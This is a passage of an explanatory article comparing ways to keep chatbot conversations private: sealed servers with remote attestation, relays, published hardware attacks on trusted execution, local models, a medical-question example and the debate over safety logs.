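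Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Google followed with Private AI Compute in November 2025. Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, appeared around the start of 2026, and Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp in May 2026.

The user's device needs to know that it is talking to a sealed server before it sends anything. It finds out through remote attestation:

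1. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software in the sealed area. Any change to the software produces a different hash.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a key that only genuine chips should have. It also vouches for an encryption key that belongs to the sealed area.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved software.
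4. If either check fails, the device sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can open it.
5. The model answers inside the sealed area, which encrypts the reply and erases the prompt.

Most of these systems add a relay. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) explains that WhatsApp's requests pass through the internet company Fastly, which can see who is asking but not what they ask. Meta's ordinary servers receive the encrypted text without the user's identity. Unlike with Duck.ai, no single company handles both the user's identity and the text in readable form, as long as Fastly and Meta don't cooperate.

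Attestation shows which software is running, but somebody still has to inspect that software to determine whether it is safe. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish every version within 90 days of logging it. A new version could therefore handle requests for nearly three months before outsiders can examine it, but Apple couldn't later hide having used it. Apple also left out remote access and general-purpose logging, so an engineer repairing a fault has no easy way to copy a prompt.

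Google's system let outsiders check less at launch. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the company publishes hashes of its server software but was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days on a review that left out the AMD-based sealed platform and the phone apps.

An outside review by Trail of Bits, another security firm, found 28 faults in the system behind Incognito Chat, eight of them severe. One could have let the software that manages the server read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight before release, according to Christakis and Swire.

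### Attacks on the sealed hardware

Attestation fails if an attacker obtains the key that signs it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) obtained such a key with equipment costing under $1,000. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

The attack exploits the way server processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same value to the same place twice, the encrypted result is the same both times. The researchers put a probe between an Intel processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted values, and matched them to pieces of a calculation. They recovered the processor's secret key by watching it sign something once.

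With that key, they could make an unsealed computer pass as a sealed one. A user's device would find a valid signature and send its prompt to a machine whose operator could read everything. The researchers also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running a chatbot interface with no protection at all. AMD's chips were vulnerable to a related attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix, because its product isn't meant to withstand physical attacks.

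That answer is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts. It is much weaker for a chatbot, because the prompt is sealed so that users don't have to trust the operator, and the operator has the machines in its own building. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Apple described a similar approach in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its June 2026 announcement that it would also use Google's data centres. It keeps a public record of the approved hardware, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to defeat the check.

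Apple also tries to limit what a successful attacker gains. Its relay and routing hide who sent each request, so an attacker who breaks into one server can't steer a chosen person's prompts to it. The attacker would get a small, mixed share of everyone's requests.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-based attack to defeat AMD's protection against tampering with sealed data. CacheWarp required control of the software that manages the server. In 2025, Google found that someone with administrator rights could load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's Milan server chips derive their attestation keys. *SparSEEty* (2026) uses traces left by a model's calculations to recover pieces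 of text from AI systems that skip parts of those calculations to save work.

These are researchers' demonstrations, and most require far more skill than opening an unprotected database. A sealed service is a real improvement on an ordinary one, but "nobody can read it" is too strong, because the user still has to trust the chip makers, the people who write and check the software, and whoever guards the building.

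### Models on the user's own device

Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its files, and run it with a free program. After the download, the program generates answers on the user's own computer and can work without an internet connection.

When a model runs on the user's own device, no provider has a copy of the chats that could be stolen from its database or demanded in court. The user still has to trust the program's developer, because a careless or dishonest developer could release a program that uploads chats. Features such as web search also send queries to outside services. If the program saves a history on the device, an infostealer can copy it, police can read it in a lawful search, and an automatic backup may upload it to the cloud.

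The main limit is memory. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and the space they need is roughly:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 15.5 GB of memory and one with 120 billion needs about 60 GB. Many phones have 8 to 12 GB, shared among everything they run. Good laptops can run the 31-billion-parameter model, though often slowly. According to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), Apple built its sealed servers because the models it wanted to use exceed what is practical on battery-powered devices.

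The four methods protect against different people:

| | Thief with the account password | Intruder at the company running the model | Someone using the unlocked device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Finds no saved chat | May find the text and its link to the account for up to 30 days | Finds no saved chat |
| Duck.ai with an ordinary model | Has no chatbot account to enter, if the user hasn't subscribed | May find the text, but no IP address | Can read chats saved in the browser |
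| Sealed service | Depends on whether the service saves a history | Has to break the seal | Depends on whether the service saves a history |
| Local model | Has no account to enter | Has no such company to attack | Can read whatever the program saved |

### One medical question, asked four ways

Ingrid Solheim, an invented patient, gets a letter from her clinic saying that her first HIV test was "reactive", and she wants to know what that means. She can paste the whole letter, including her name and date of birth, into a chat, or she can type "What happens after a reactive HIV screening test?"

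| Service | If she pastes the letter | If she types only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ChatGPT account | OpenAI has her name and result, linked to her account, until she deletes the chat | OpenAI has the question, linked to her account, until she deletes the chat |
| Temporary chat | The same, for up to 30 days | The same, for up to 30 days |
| Duck.ai with an ordinary model | The model provider receives her name and result, without an account or IP address | The model provider receives a question from an unknown person |
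| Local model | The letter stays on her computer | The question stays on her computer |

The relay greatly reduces the exposure from the short question but does very little for the letter. Anyone who reads the letter learns that Ingrid Solheim had a reactive HIV test, even though DuckDuckGo is right that nobody can tell whether she sent the prompt herself or someone else, such as her sister or doctor, pasted in the letter.

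The service also sends her name more than once, because it resends the letter with every later question in that chat. Starting a new chat without the letter avoids this.

Duck.ai also offers two models on sealed servers run by a company called Tinfoil. DuckDuckGo says that Tinfoil can't read prompts or replies, which would protect the text of the letter from the model's host. But even with these models, DuckDuckGo sends uploaded images and files, including any photo of the letter, outside the encrypted channel to another company that checks them for child sexual abuse material. That company doesn't get Ingrid's IP address, but the photo would show her name.

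She loses almost nothing by typing only her question and leaving out the letter, because anyone with a reactive screening test needs a second test to confirm it. For a long list of blood values, she would need to include the numbers and perhaps her age and sex, but still not her name. If she uses a local model, a small one may be wrong more often, and a wrong answer about a medical result could harm her more than a stored question would.

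### What users give up

The first features users lose with these services are chat history and memory. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat does not keep a conversation after the user closes it, so someone managing a long illness would have to explain it again each time. Christakis and Swire consider this a serious loss, since much of a chatbot's value for health or legal problems comes from using what the user said before.

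A service can preserve history without being able to read it, though. Duck.ai's optional backup encrypts chats with a key held only on the user's devices. The provider can't help if the user loses that key, but this is a smaller drawback than having no history. Memory is harder to keep private, because the stored facts have to reach the model each time and the sealed server needs a safe way to receive them.

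Strong models can be sealed. Google says it runs its latest Gemini models in Private AI Compute. But a company can only seal a model it has the right to run, and the owners of the strongest models rarely let others run them. Duck.ai's two sealed models are both open-weight, while Claude Opus 5.5, the most capable Anthropic model it offers, runs on ordinary servers. Confer's users may not know which model they are using. In *Confer*, heise online could not establish which model the service used and assumed it was an open one.

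Some features are also missing. Incognito Chat launched without image uploads or image generation. A local model has no up-to-date information unless the program adds a web search, which sends part of the question to someone else.

Duck.ai's sealed models are free, but its strongest ordinary models require a subscription, which creates a payment record. Confer charged $35 a month for unlimited use at launch, compared with about $20 for a typical chatbot subscription. A local model costs nothing per question, but a computer that can run a good one is expensive.

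### Whether safety requires logs

Providers argue that they need to read and keep some chats to catch abuse that shows up only across many requests, which is the reason for Anthropic's 30-day rule for its most capable models. Logs also let a provider find out afterwards what its safeguards missed. A company that can read chats can also report threats to the police, as OpenAI could have done before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

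A service can check a conversation without keeping it. In Meta's design, the model can refuse a request, and separate classifiers inside the sealed area look for harmful prompts and replies. The system can also direct a suicidal user to a helpline or temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around the rules. None of this requires Meta to see the text. Users can choose to report a dangerous answer, which sends that exchange to Meta.

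These measures work much better against some harms than others. User reports help when the chatbot is at fault, but people planning an attack won't report their own chats. As in ordinary services, classifiers miss requests that people disguise as fiction or build up slowly, but here nobody at the company can study the failures. A system that doesn't retain sessions also can't detect a pattern across weeks.

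A provider could keep only flagged chats, or a count of violations instead of the text, as a middle ground between full logs and none. When a user turns off Keep Activity, Google normally keeps new chats with the account for days instead of months, which suggests that there is room to store less. If days are long enough for safety monitoring, safety doesn't explain why the default is so much longer.

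Providers also have a legal interest in whether they can read chats. Christakis and Swire point out that lawsuits over harmful chats often depend on what the company knew, so a company that can't read its users' chats leaves less evidence against itself. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have designed the system better. Christakis and Swire expect scrutiny to move from how staff handled a particular conversation to how the company set its classifiers and refusals before release.

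Police would lose one source of evidence but keep many others, including phones, location records and cloud backups. Those sources are more useful for investigating a crime than for preventing one, because investigators first need a reason to look at someone. Adults at risk of suicide may lose less protection than it seems, because OpenAI's 2025 policy was not to refer such cases to the police. OpenAI made an exception for teenagers in immediate danger, so they would lose more.

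The argument for keeping logs is strongest for models that could help someone do great damage and that people can't get elsewhere. It is weaker for models people can download, because anyone determined to avoid monitoring can run one at home, while someone who asks a hosted service about a test result leaves a record.
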